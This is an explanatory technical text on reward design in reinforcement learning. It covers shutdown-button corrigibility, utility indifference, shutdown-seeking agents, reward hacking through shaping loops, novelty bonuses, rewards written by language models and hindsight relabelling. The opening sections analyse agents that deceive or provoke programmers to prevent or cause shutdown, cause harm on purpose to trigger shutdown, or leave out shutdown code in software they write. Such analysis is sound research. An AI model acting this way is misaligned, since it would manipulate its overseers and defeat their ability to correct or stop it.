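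In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent values the result by its normal utility function. If they do, it uses a shutdown function, which assigns a high value h to shutting down and a lower value to anything else. The agent therefore shuts down once they press the button, whatever the exact value of h. But h also affects the agent's first action.

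Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. At a cost of 1, the agent can deceive them so that they press it only 10% of the time, or provoke them so that they press it 90% of the time. The cost counts only if the agent goes on running. The expected values are:

- leaving the programmers alone: 5 + 0.5h
- preventing a press: 8.1 + 0.1h
- provoking a press: 0.9 + 0.9h

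The agent prevents the press if h is below 7.75 and provokes one if h is above 10.25. Between those values it leaves the programmers alone, but this safe range narrows towards 10 as manipulation becomes easier.

Soares and colleagues proved that both thresholds exist in general when an agent can give up some utility to change the chance of a press. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility and need no special assumptions about shutdown or the agent.

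Too high a value is especially dangerous if the agent can't press the button itself. The programmers use the button to stop harmful behaviour, so the agent may do harm on purpose to make them press it.

Another option is to penalise the agent for deception and for interfering with the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues want an agent with no incentive to influence the programmers. They reject the penalty because the agent would still have that incentive, and so would look for ways to influence them that the penalty doesn't cover.

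### Compensating the agent

In the example, setting h to exactly 10 would remove both incentives. But the value of normal operation changes as the agent runs. An agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown, while one that suffers a setback may prefer to be shut down.

The proposed correction, called utility indifference, is to keep adjusting the value of shutdown so that the agent always expects the same value whether or not somebody presses the button. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (2010), in which Armstrong imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that cares about the explosion can try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considers an AI that is indifferent to the explosion.

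Let U_N be the normal utility function and U_S the shutdown function. If the programmers press the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives U_S plus a compensation B(a):

$$B(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a]$$

E stands for expected value. The first term gives the agent the value it would expect if nobody pressed the button, and the second cancels the value it expects from shutting down. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the expected value of action a now equals the first term. In the example, leaving the programmers alone is worth 10 and either kind of manipulation is worth 9, so the agent leaves them alone.

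The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the compensation depends only on its earlier action, not on what it does next.

An objection is that the agent now acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to control when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent just watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

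This problem is worst for goals that agents rarely reach. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds 5% of the time and a delivery is worth 1, so its expected value is normally 0.05. If it arranges for somebody to press its button after every failure, the button stays unpressed only when it has delivered the parcel, so the expected value rises to 1. The robot would give up as much as 0.95 in value to secure this arrangement. Its chance of success would also stop affecting which plan it chooses, since a plan that works once in a million attempts would have the same value.

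Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent could use counterfactual reasoning instead. It would consider what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, not what is likely given that nobody did. In the coin example, the coin would land tails half the time, so the arm would be worth no more than watching. They left the details for future work.

They consider another objection harder to answer. Arbital's online article *Utility indifference* lists three goals for the method: the agent should not want to cause a press, not want to prevent one, and want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. The compensation in Soares and colleagues' version does not achieve the third.

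Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and leaving out the code that halts the machines when someone presses the shutdown button saves it 0.01 in utility. The omission may lower the shutdown function's value by 1,000, but the compensation rises by 1,000.01 to make up for it, so the agent leaves the code out.

Soares and colleagues found no correction that satisfied all their requirements. They mention a version by Armstrong that avoids the problem with the machines, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much of its normal goal an agent should sacrifice to preserve the switch. If preserving the switch took priority over everything else, the agent might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

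### Shutdown as the only goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an agent whose only goal is to be shut down. The designer puts barriers in the way of shutdown and removes them once the agent has done useful work. The fallback outcome is therefore the agent's primary goal, and the agent pursues the designer's primary objective only as a means to it.

The agent does not switch between goals. It always has a reason to cause its own shutdown and never has a reason to prevent it, and the proposal uses this incentive as a tripwire. For example, a designer worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. If the agent learned to break codes, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill on anything else.

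Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is less likely than other goals to lead to endless precautions. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips may keep counting them, or make more in case it miscounted. An agent that has shut down can do nothing further, although it might still take precautions beforehand in case its attempt fails.

Soares and colleagues' objection to a high reward for shutdown applies fully here. The agent may manipulate people into shutting it down. This could make it unsafe, or useless because it keeps shutting down before doing any work.

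Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a problem with the barriers, and that the agent's goal lets designers fail safely and try again. If an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get itself switched off, the designers can change its surroundings so that such images no longer get it switched off. They suggest a slow shutdown, in which the designers cut the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but is not fully shut down. The agent may then find that doing the work is a better way to reach its goal.

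This reply is weaker for tasks that the agent rarely completes. Suppose the agent has one attempt at a task that succeeds 5% of the time, and is allowed to shut down only if it succeeds. The agent does better by misbehaving if that gets it shut down more than 5% of the time, and people would normally switch off a misbehaving agent far more often. With a discount factor of 0.99, a guaranteed shutdown would have to take about 300 steps before it was worth less to the agent than a 5% chance of an immediate one. The designers could also let the agent shut down after an honest attempt, but they would then have to tell whether the attempt was honest.

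Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to test whether the process is safe, and then giving deployed agents other goals. This avoids manipulation of users, but it also removes the tripwire from deployed agents.

Training could also instill the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value the press itself, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson still expect the goal of shutting down to be considerably easier to train than utility indifference, which needs a precise balance between two utility functions. They accept that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to change its goal, since the change would make it less likely to shut down.

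## Rewarding progress or novelty on top of the goal

When a goal is reachable but hard to discover, the agent needs extra reward during the attempt rather than after it has failed. Designers usually reward either progress towards the goal or visits to unfamiliar states. Either kind of reward can greatly shorten training, but the agent can also get more reward from it than from reaching the goal.

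### Earning progress by going back and forth

Suppose the delivery robot starts 20 steps from the room. A delivery earns 1 and ends the episode, and each step that brings the robot closer earns 0.1, including the last one. A step back earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that steps forward and back forever earns

$$0.1\,(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-\gamma^2}\approx 5.0$$

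The delivery is worth only 1. A robot that drives straight to the room earns about 2.6 in total, even with the progress rewards it collects on the way.

The robot still has no reason to finish when it is one step from the room. Finishing from there earns 1.1, while turning round and going back and forth earns 4.97. The designer could raise the reward for delivery, but finishing is better only when that reward exceeds about 4.87. With a discount factor of 0.999, it has to exceed about 50.

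A goal that the agent rarely achieves needs an even larger correction. If the room is locked nine days in ten and the episode ends when the robot tries the door, the robot collects the delivery reward on one try in ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delivery reward then has to exceed 49.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

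The best-known case is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but they rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. According to DeepMind (2020), this changed the best policy to circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The learning algorithm worked correctly in that it found a policy with a high reward.

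### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these loops. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the delivery robot, the potential could be 0.1 for each step of progress from base. The first step forward earns 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The step back gives −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns exactly zero. If the designer instead added 0.1 for each step forward and subtracted 0.1 for each step back, an endless loop would earn about 0.05 in total. The factor γ in the formula removes that remainder.

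The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After N steps, what remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

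If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best.

The argument works from any state, so it also applies to single actions. Shaping lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so their order doesn't change.

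Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other shaping rewards can still be harmless, but the designer has to check each one against the particular task. For example, a reward for passing a checkpoint cannot cause an endless loop if the robot can pass the checkpoint only once.

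The theorem also means that a potential can't serve as a fallback. If the room is sealed, every policy earns zero from the primary objective, and they all still tie after shaping. Giving a state near the base a high potential doesn't help, because the robot's total is the same wherever it goes. To make returning to the base the best policy, the designer has to add a reward for it that isn't potential-based.

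### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem establishes which policy is best under the reward, but not whether a learner finds that policy, how soon it does so, or what goal a trained network ends up pursuing.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose Q-values start at the potentials. The potential works like a first guess at each state's value. Such guesses can matter a great deal, as the higher starting values did in the 20-junction corridor.

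The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, the best action in any state has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Knowing those values would mean having already solved the task, so designers have to use an estimate, such as distance to the goal.

A bad estimate can slow learning. Suppose the potential rises as the robot's straight-line distance to the room shrinks, but the only open route first leads away from the room. The robot loses reward when it starts along that route and gains reward when it moves toward the room along a blocked one. It recovers the lost reward if it continues along the open route to the room, but it has to get there to learn this. The best policy is unchanged, but the robot may take longer to learn it than it would without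 shaping.

The guarantee also depends on how the designer handles the end of an episode. In the sum above, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes if the task goes on forever, but most training episodes stop after a limited number of steps. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states:

| Final state | Task reward | Potential | Task reward plus shaping |
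|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent chooses between them from a state with a potential of 0. It should go to the second, but with shaping it prefers the first whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Nearly all designers use a much higher value.

Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward for the last step. This doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have different potentials too. His later solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode stops. If the agent collected shaping rewards by moving to states with higher potentials, the last step cancels those rewards. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

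This includes episodes that end because time runs out. Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot a reward of 0.3 for being at base when the episode ends, and the potential is 0.1 per step of progress. A robot outside the locked room has a potential of 2. If the designer leaves that potential in place at the time limit, waiting at the door is worth more than going home, so the shaping reward cancels the fallback. Setting the final potential to zero makes going home worth more than waiting again.

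### Distance rewards that trap the learner

A shaping reward can also fail when the goal is still the best place to end up. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied a reward that an agent receives once, at the end of an episode. The agent earns 1 if it finishes within a small distance of the goal and otherwise loses an amount equal to its remaining distance, so no end state scores higher than the goal.

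A learner can still get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change in behaviour lowers its score. A robot may be three metres from the room but on the wrong side of a wall, and any route round the wall first takes it further away. Small changes to its policy leave it further from the room when the episode ends, so training keeps bringing it back to the wall.

If success is uncertain, the distance reward can also change which policy is best. Suppose one route reaches the room one time in ten and otherwise leaves the robot 20 metres away, while another always ends one metre short. The second route scores higher, at −1 against an average of −17.9, although only the first ever delivers a parcel. The distance reward is therefore least reliable for goals that even a good policy rarely reaches.

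Trott and colleagues proposed a remedy for local optima called Sibling Rivalry:

1. The agent runs its current policy twice, with the same start and the same goal.
2. If a run reaches the goal, it earns 1, as before.
3. Otherwise, the run loses its distance to the goal but gets back its distance from the place where the other run ended. The total can't rise above zero.
4. The agent learns from the run that ended further from the goal. It ignores the closer run unless that run reached the goal or the two ended near each other.

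The closer run serves as an estimate of where the trap is. Suppose it ended behind the wall, three metres from the room. The other run scores −3 if it ended 3.5 metres from the room and half a metre from the first run, but −1 if it ended five metres from the room and four metres from the first run. The agent therefore scores higher by moving away from the wall, even though this takes it further from the room. Once nearly every run reaches the goal, the extra terms disappear, leaving only the sparse reward.

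In a two-dimensional maze, a standard policy gradient algorithm with the plain distance reward never reached the goal. With Sibling Rivalry, it reached the goal in all five training runs. Sibling Rivalry also succeeded where the plain distance reward failed in another maze, in which the agent controlled a simulated four-legged robot. An agent with a curiosity bonus reached the goal of that maze in two of five runs.

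Distance rewards can also trap agents where there are no walls. In one test, the agent had to reproduce a pattern on a 13-by-13 grid by moving around and switching pixels on or off. Early in training, it switched pixels almost at random, which usually made the grid less like the pattern, so an agent with the plain distance reward learned not to touch the pixels at all. In a similar building task in Minecraft, an agent with the same reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry avoided both outcomes.

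The method needs a measure of distance and requires the designer to run complete episodes in pairs, which is easy in a simulator but harder with a physical robot. It also assumes that some policy can reach the goal. If the goal is in a sealed room that the agent can't enter, the agent never returns to the plain sparse reward and keeps scoring higher for ending its runs in different places.

### Rewards for novelty

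A designer who can't measure progress can reward the agent for finding something new. The agent computes this intrinsic reward from its own experience, so the designer needs no map of the building and no distance to the goal. Three common versions differ in how they measure novelty:

- **Visit counts**: the agent keeps count of how often it has been in each state, and the bonus shrinks as the count rises.
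- **Prediction error**: the agent trains a model to predict what happens after each action, and the bonus is the size of the model's error.
- **Random network distillation (RND)**: one neural network with random, fixed parameters turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the agent trains a second network to reproduce them. The bonus is the second network's error, which is usually large for unfamiliar observations and falls as they become familiar.

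Plain visit counts work poorly with camera images because the images rarely repeat exactly. The other two methods use neural networks, which can treat similar images alike.

In a building where nothing changes, all three bonuses fade as the robot becomes familiar with the rooms, until only the delivery reward is left. The bonus then affects the order in which the robot tries things but not what it finally does. If a source of novelty never runs out, the bonus doesn't fade, and the robot may prefer it to the goal.

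The undated post *Goal Hijacking* uses an inequality to compare the two options. Let b be a constant bonus for each step in an endless supply of new states, and let γ be the discount factor. A robot that collects the bonus forever earns b/(1 − γ). A robot that goes to the room instead earns the bonus only until it gets there, plus the discounted reward for the delivery.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a guaranteed delivery after 20 steps, an agent earns more discounted reward by pursuing novelty forever if the bonus is above about 0.01 per step. If the delivery succeeds only 5% of the time and the episode ends either way, a bonus of 0.0005 per step is enough. A bonus too small to affect an agent when its goal is easy can therefore lead it to pursue novelty instead when the goal is unlikely.

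If the goal is impossible, the agent can earn reward only for novelty. The robot outside the sealed room explores the building for as long as it finds something new. The designer has in effect made exploration the fallback objective, probably without meaning to.

### Unpredictable noise

Random events can provide endless novelty even in a small building. A common example is a television showing static. An agent rewarded for prediction error can never learn to predict the next image, so it can keep earning a bonus by watching the screen. A lobby where people cross in all directions might have the same effect on the delivery robot.

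RND avoids part of this problem. Its second network learns to reproduce a fixed function of the agent's current image rather than predict the next one, so an unpredictable change between familiar images earns the agent little reward. But if each image is new, the error, and therefore the reward, may stay high.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested RND in such an environment. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent on a spot at the top of a small map. A corridor along the bottom contained red dots, which moved to new random positions at the start of each episode. The agent could see only the five-by-five-pixel area around it.

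The dots provided a bonus throughout training and were easier to find than the reward at the top. Over five runs, the agent with RND did worse on average than an agent that received only the task reward. The dots distracted the agent even though they moved only between episodes, which is a weaker disturbance than constant static.

### Bonuses that help in some games and hurt in others

Researchers often test novelty bonuses on Atari games. Random play soon scores points in some of these games, but almost never does in Montezuma's Revenge. RND performs far better than an agent with the task reward alone in Montezuma's Revenge, but much worse in James Bond.

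Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Taïga and others, which found that novelty bonuses do not consistently beat simple random exploration across Atari games. Their own tests on 61 games found the same result. They trained each method at least five times per game and estimated that a run with RND would outscore a run with only the task reward 49% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 52%.

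The usual way to combine the rewards is to maximise

$$r_E + \lambda\, r_I$$

where r_E is the task reward, r_I is the novelty bonus and λ is a fixed weight. In a subset of games, Chen and colleagues tried several values of λ, and none was consistently best. A weight that helped in James Bond did harm in Yars' Revenge. The right weight also wasn't obvious from the difficulty of the game. Researchers regard James Bond as easy to explore, yet the agent did better there with a high weight on novelty than with a low one.

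Gradually reducing the bonus during training is a reasonable compromise, and it worked better overall than a fixed weight. But the designer has to guess when the agent will have explored enough. If the agent rarely reaches the goal, the bonus may fade before the first success.

### Adjusting the bonus during training

Chen and colleagues therefore proposed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which adjusts the balance between the task reward and the bonus as training goes on. "Extrinsic" refers to the task reward and "intrinsic" to the bonus. The agent should collect as much of both as it can, but only with policies that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy:

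$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_E(\pi')$$

J_E is a policy's expected return from the task reward, and J_{E+I} is its expected return from both rewards together. The agent doesn't know the highest possible task return, so it trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses that policy's return instead. It enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier α, which changes the reward for the first policy to

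$$(1+\alpha)\,r_E+\lambda\, r_I$$

A higher α gives the task more weight. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The mixed policy, trained on both rewards, controls the agent. The algorithm uses its experience to improve the task-only policy.
2. When this stops producing gains, the task-only policy takes control. The algorithm uses its experience to improve the mixed policy.
3. When this stops producing gains too, the algorithm compares the two policies' task returns. If the mixed policy earns less than the task-only policy, α rises. If it earns more, α falls.
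4. The cycle starts again with the new α.

Each policy learns from the other's experience, so the two must behave fairly similarly, and the algorithm limits how much an update can exploit differences between them. Chen and colleagues found that switching stages after every update worsened performance, probably because neither policy had enough time to improve.

On the map with the red dots, α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, which gave novelty more influence. It levelled off as the agent began to find the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO outperformed both RND and the agent with only the task reward, which sometimes failed to find the spot at the top without a bonus to guide it.

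EIPO's gains across the 61 Atari games were consistent but not overwhelming. It outscored the agent trained only on the task reward 65% of the time (confidence interval 62% to 67%), and the version with a gradually shrinking bonus 59% of the time.

The average could hide a loss in the hardest games, so Chen and colleagues looked separately at the games where RND had beaten training on the task reward alone. In those games, EIPO's mean normalised score was 436, compared with 385 for RND and 427 for a version of RND that rescales the task reward. The confidence intervals were too wide (109 to 875 for EIPO) to show a clear difference. The results suggest that EIPO kept most of the benefit of the bonus, but not that it explores better.

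A related method that kept the two policies similar but didn't compare their task returns scored only 1.5 in these games. Chen and colleagues conclude that the constraint matters, not just the second policy. Other designs keep the bonus out of the task policy's reward by training a separate policy for each objective.

EIPO still depends on the quality of the bonus. Its gains were less consistent with a bonus based on prediction error than with RND. Chen and colleagues did not determine whether that bonus was worse or whether EIPO's settings didn't suit it.

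The constraint has no effect on an agent that has never succeeded. Both policies earn zero task reward, so the mixed policy meets the constraint whatever it does, and only novelty guides it. This is useful while the robot is still looking for a reachable room. If the room is sealed, the two policies' returns never differ, and nothing triggers EIPO to reduce the influence of novelty.

### Rewards written by language models

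Designers now sometimes ask a language model to write the reward. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, tested this on five simulated robot tasks. A system had to turn a plain-English description into a whole training set-up, including the reward and the rules for ending an episode. The researchers then used the set-up to train a policy and checked whether the policy did the task.

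They compared their own system, ARPG, with two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.2. ARPG splits the design among several language-model agents, which define the objective, then the variables, then the constraints, and finally write the reward. Each system had ten attempts per task. The table shows in how many attempts the code ran, then in how many the trained policy succeeded.

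| Task | ARPG | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 6, 6 |
| Walk on four legs | 9, 9 | 9, 0 | 8, 4 |
| Walk on two legs | 7, 4 | 9, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Move an arm to a target | 9, 9 | 10, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Lift an object | 9, 4 | 9, 0 | 6, 0 |

In nearly every attempt, Claude Code wrote code that ran, but none of its policies learned to walk or lift. Je-Gal and colleagues inspected failed designs and found some rewards based on quantities that did not match the robot's observations, some episodes that ended when the robot could still have recovered, and some additional reward terms that weakened or hid the main signal.

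One reward for the four-legged robot included these terms:

$$2.0\,v\,h\,u + 0.8\,u + 0.5\,h + 0.4\,z$$

Here v is forward speed, and h, u and z reward the robot for facing forward, staying upright and keeping its body at the right height. The full reward also penalized sideways and vertical movement, jumping, a low body and falling over.

Suppose h, u and z each range from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still in a perfect posture earns 1.7 per step. One that stumbles forward at a speed of 0.5, with h and u both at 0.5 and z at 1, earns 1.3 before any penalties. Standing still therefore earns more reward than a clumsy first attempt to walk. If the designer had rewarded speed directly instead of multiplying it by posture, the same stumble would have earned about 2.05.

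Under this reward, a robot that walks perfectly at a speed of 1 earns 3.7, which is more than it would earn by standing still. But as with distance rewards, the learner has to get through a period of lower scores first. The one-legged hopper that earned points for not falling over had a similar problem.

Je-Gal and colleagues found the same pattern in a reward for the two-legged robot, with larger penalties. They recommend rewarding forward movement directly and adding the posture terms to that reward, as ARPG's successful design for that robot did.

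These examples were selected from failures, and the paper doesn't report how often each fault occurred. ARPG differed from the coding agents in many ways, so its higher success rates don't measure how much the reward terms mattered. Badly balanced reward weights also caused some of ARPG's failures.

In some rewards for the lifting task, the language model added several shaping terms, including ones for approaching the object and opening the gripper to the right width. But the rewards for height and success stayed at zero until a yes-or-no test detected a firm grasp, so the main objective was still a sparse reward.

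## Training on other tasks without changing the goal

Progress rewards and novelty bonuses are part of the score the agent maximises, so the designer has to balance them against the goal. The designer can avoid this by making the second objective auxiliary and training the final policy on the primary reward alone.

### Practising other skills

In Scheduled Auxiliary Control, Riedmiller and colleagues gave each auxiliary task its own policy. The system relies on off-policy learning, which lets one policy learn from actions that another chose. Q-learning is off-policy because it updates towards the value of the best next action even if the agent took a different one. If the delivery robot's door-opening policy happens to end up in the right room, the delivery policy can learn from that run too.

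In the corridor with 20 junctions, finding the room by chance and learning the turns one at a time took about two million episodes. If the robot also has an auxiliary reward for reaching a lobby after the tenth junction, it learns the way there in about 2,000 episodes. A scheduler can then run the lobby policy and then the delivery policy. Learning the other ten junctions takes about 2,000 more episodes, plus those in which the scheduler picks a different order. This saving depends on the lobby being on the route.

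The scheduler records the average primary return that followed each of its choices over the last 50 runs. If R(T) is that average for task T, it picks T with probability

$$P(T)=\frac{e^{R(T)/\eta}}{\sum_{T'} e^{R(T')/\eta}}$$

The temperature η controls how strongly the scheduler favours the task with the highest average. With averages of 0, 0 and 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1, it picks the third task 79% of the time. Auxiliary rewards don't enter the formula, so a task that earns high auxiliary reward but never leads to a delivery gets no preference. Before the first delivery, all the averages are zero, so the scheduler picks at random.

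Riedmiller and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to stack one block on another, with 13 auxiliary tasks such as touching a block or moving it. Over five runs, an agent with a random schedule learned to stack reliably after about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, and an agent with the learned scheduler learned faster. A standard algorithm without auxiliary tasks never learned. Another version trained the auxiliary policies, but only the main policy controlled the arm. It learned later and less reliably, so much of the benefit came from carrying out the auxiliary tasks.

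The scheduler mattered more in a harder task, where the arm had to open a box and put two blocks inside. Only the agent with the learned scheduler put in both, while the one with a random schedule put in one. On a physical arm, the system learned to lift a block in about ten hours and then did so in all of about 50 trials.

In *What, not how*, Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues (2020) compared using separate policies to using a single summed reward. Their robot had to insert a star-shaped peg into a matching hole. If the peg lay the wrong way round, the robot had to turn it over, but its gripper could not do this while holding the peg. The designers rewarded several skills, such as grasping, but did not reward turning the peg.

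An agent that maximised the average of the skill rewards and the insertion reward learned to push the peg close to the hole and got stuck there. When separate policies learned from the same skill rewards, the physical robot made its first insertion after 5,000 episodes, or nearly five days. After 21,000 episodes it succeeded 85% of the time when the peg started the right way round and 73% when it didn't. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the separate rewards may not explain the whole difference. Vezzani and colleagues accept that a better-shaped reward might have worked.

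### Borrowing actions from a shaped agent

The auxiliary policy can also attempt the same task as the main one, using a shaped reward. In *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), a main agent learns only from the sparse reward and an auxiliary agent learns from the shaped one. The auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the actions at first, and its share later falls to zero. Both agents learn from the same runs. When the main agent learns from an action the auxiliary agent chose, the algorithm weights that action by the main agent's probability of choosing it divided by the auxiliary agent's. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the weight is 0.2.

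The tests used a simple strategy game, with ten runs per task. The table gives average scores on the sparse reward, which is the designer's real goal. "Skipping" means an agent ignores any batch of experience in which it earned no reward.

| Training | Attack the enemy | Build combat units | Beat a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
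| Guidance, short handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Guidance, short handover, skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Guidance, long handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Guidance, long handover, skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

Huang and Ontañón introduced skipping because the main agent sometimes learned nothing useful. They suspected that too many updates on zero reward had made its policy settle too early. Skipping helped in some cases and hurt in others, and they call the results inconclusive. The scores also varied widely between runs; the score of 0.52, for example, has a spread of 0.35.

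In the building task, the shaped reward gave the agent one point for each resource it gathered or brought back and seven for each combat unit. Agents trained on this reward gathered every resource on the map before building any units. With a short handover and skipping, the main agent learned to gather and build at the same time. In one recorded game, it had three units by step 890, while an agent trained on the shaped reward took until step 1,410.

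With a long handover and skipping, the main agent also gathered everything first, although it was never rewarded for gathering. It picked up this habit from the experience it learned from. A shorter handover reduces this risk, but against the random opponent it did no better than training with the sparse reward alone.

*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) uses a controller that chooses between policies at every step, instead of fixing a handover in advance. One policy learns from the real reward, and each of the others learns from an assistance reward. The controller also learns from the real reward, so it can stop using a policy that doesn't help.

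The test was a battle in the game StarCraft in which the agents controlled three marines. The real reward was 1 for a win, and the assistance reward counted only damage to the enemy, not survival. Agents that used the assistance reward directly, alone or added to the real one, won about half their battles. Agents given only the real reward could not learn because it was too sparse. Agents with the controller won nearly 100% of the time. A rival method without a controller, which trains two policies per agent and limits how far they differ, also won nearly 100% of the time.

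Yang and colleagues also prove that their method converges to the best policy with table-based Q-learning. Such proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But an agent in a large game visits only a small fraction of the states, and its policies largely determine which ones.

### Relabelling a failed attempt

An agent can also get useful experience from its own failures. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the policy its current goal as an input and stores each run twice, once with the original goal and once with the outcome the agent reached as the goal. The reward is −1 for each step that doesn't reach the goal and 0 for a step that does.

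Suppose the delivery robot sets out for the room and ends up in the kitchen:

| Step | Reward if the goal is the room | Reward if the goal is the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Base to lobby | −1 | −1 |
| Lobby to corridor | −1 | −1 |
| Corridor to kitchen | −1 | 0 |

If the robot never reaches the room, the Q-values for the original goal all drift towards −1/(1 − γ), so every step looks equally bad. This limit is −50 for the discount factor of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used. With the kitchen as the goal, the last step has a Q-value of 0, the one before it −1, and the first −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. The robot has learned a route to the kitchen from a failed run. Because one network handles all goals, this can help it find the room if the room is near the kitchen.

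In a toy problem, an agent had to turn one random string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. Relabelling raised the longest string it could solve from 13 bits to 50. A simulated robot arm then had to push a box, slide a puck to a target, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. Over five runs, the standard algorithm solved none of these tasks. With a bonus for novel states, it made some progress on sliding, and with relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly. In the pick-up task, half the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper.

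Relabelling also helped when every episode had the same goal, but the agent learned faster when the goals varied. A designer who only needs a robot to reach one room may therefore do better by also sending it to other rooms during training.

Relabelling helps little if the agent never moves the object. The box stays where it was, so the relabelled goal is already met at the first step and the robot learns nothing about pushing. *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio, Melchiades and colleagues, 2026) found that this is a particular problem for hierarchical agents, which learn several sub-policies and when to use each. The paper adds a second kind of relabelled goal, which treats a position that the gripper reached as if the object had been there.

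With this extension, the hierarchical agent succeeded in up to 90% of episodes in tasks with objects, compared with under 11% for the same agent with ordinary relabelling or no relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues had nearly solved similar tasks with a simpler agent in 2017, so the extension mainly removes a weakness of hierarchical agents.

The extension also changes the reward. If C is the weight on keeping the gripper near the object, the reward is

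$$(1-C)\,r_{\text{goal}} + C\,r_{\text{object}}$$

where each r is 0 when the agent meets the condition and −1 otherwise. In the sliding task that Andrychowicz and colleagues describe, the target is beyond the arm's reach, so the gripper can't be next to a puck that has arrived. A successful slide then scores −C per step, while staying beside a puck that is off target scores −(1 − C). If C is above 0.5, the agent does better by never hitting the puck. The interaction term is therefore a surrogate objective, with the same need for balance as a shaped reward.

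### When success was partly luck

Relabelling is accurate if each action always has the same result, because a route that led to the kitchen once will lead there again. If luck affects the result, the relabelled records exaggerate the chance of success by an amount that can be calculated by simple counting.

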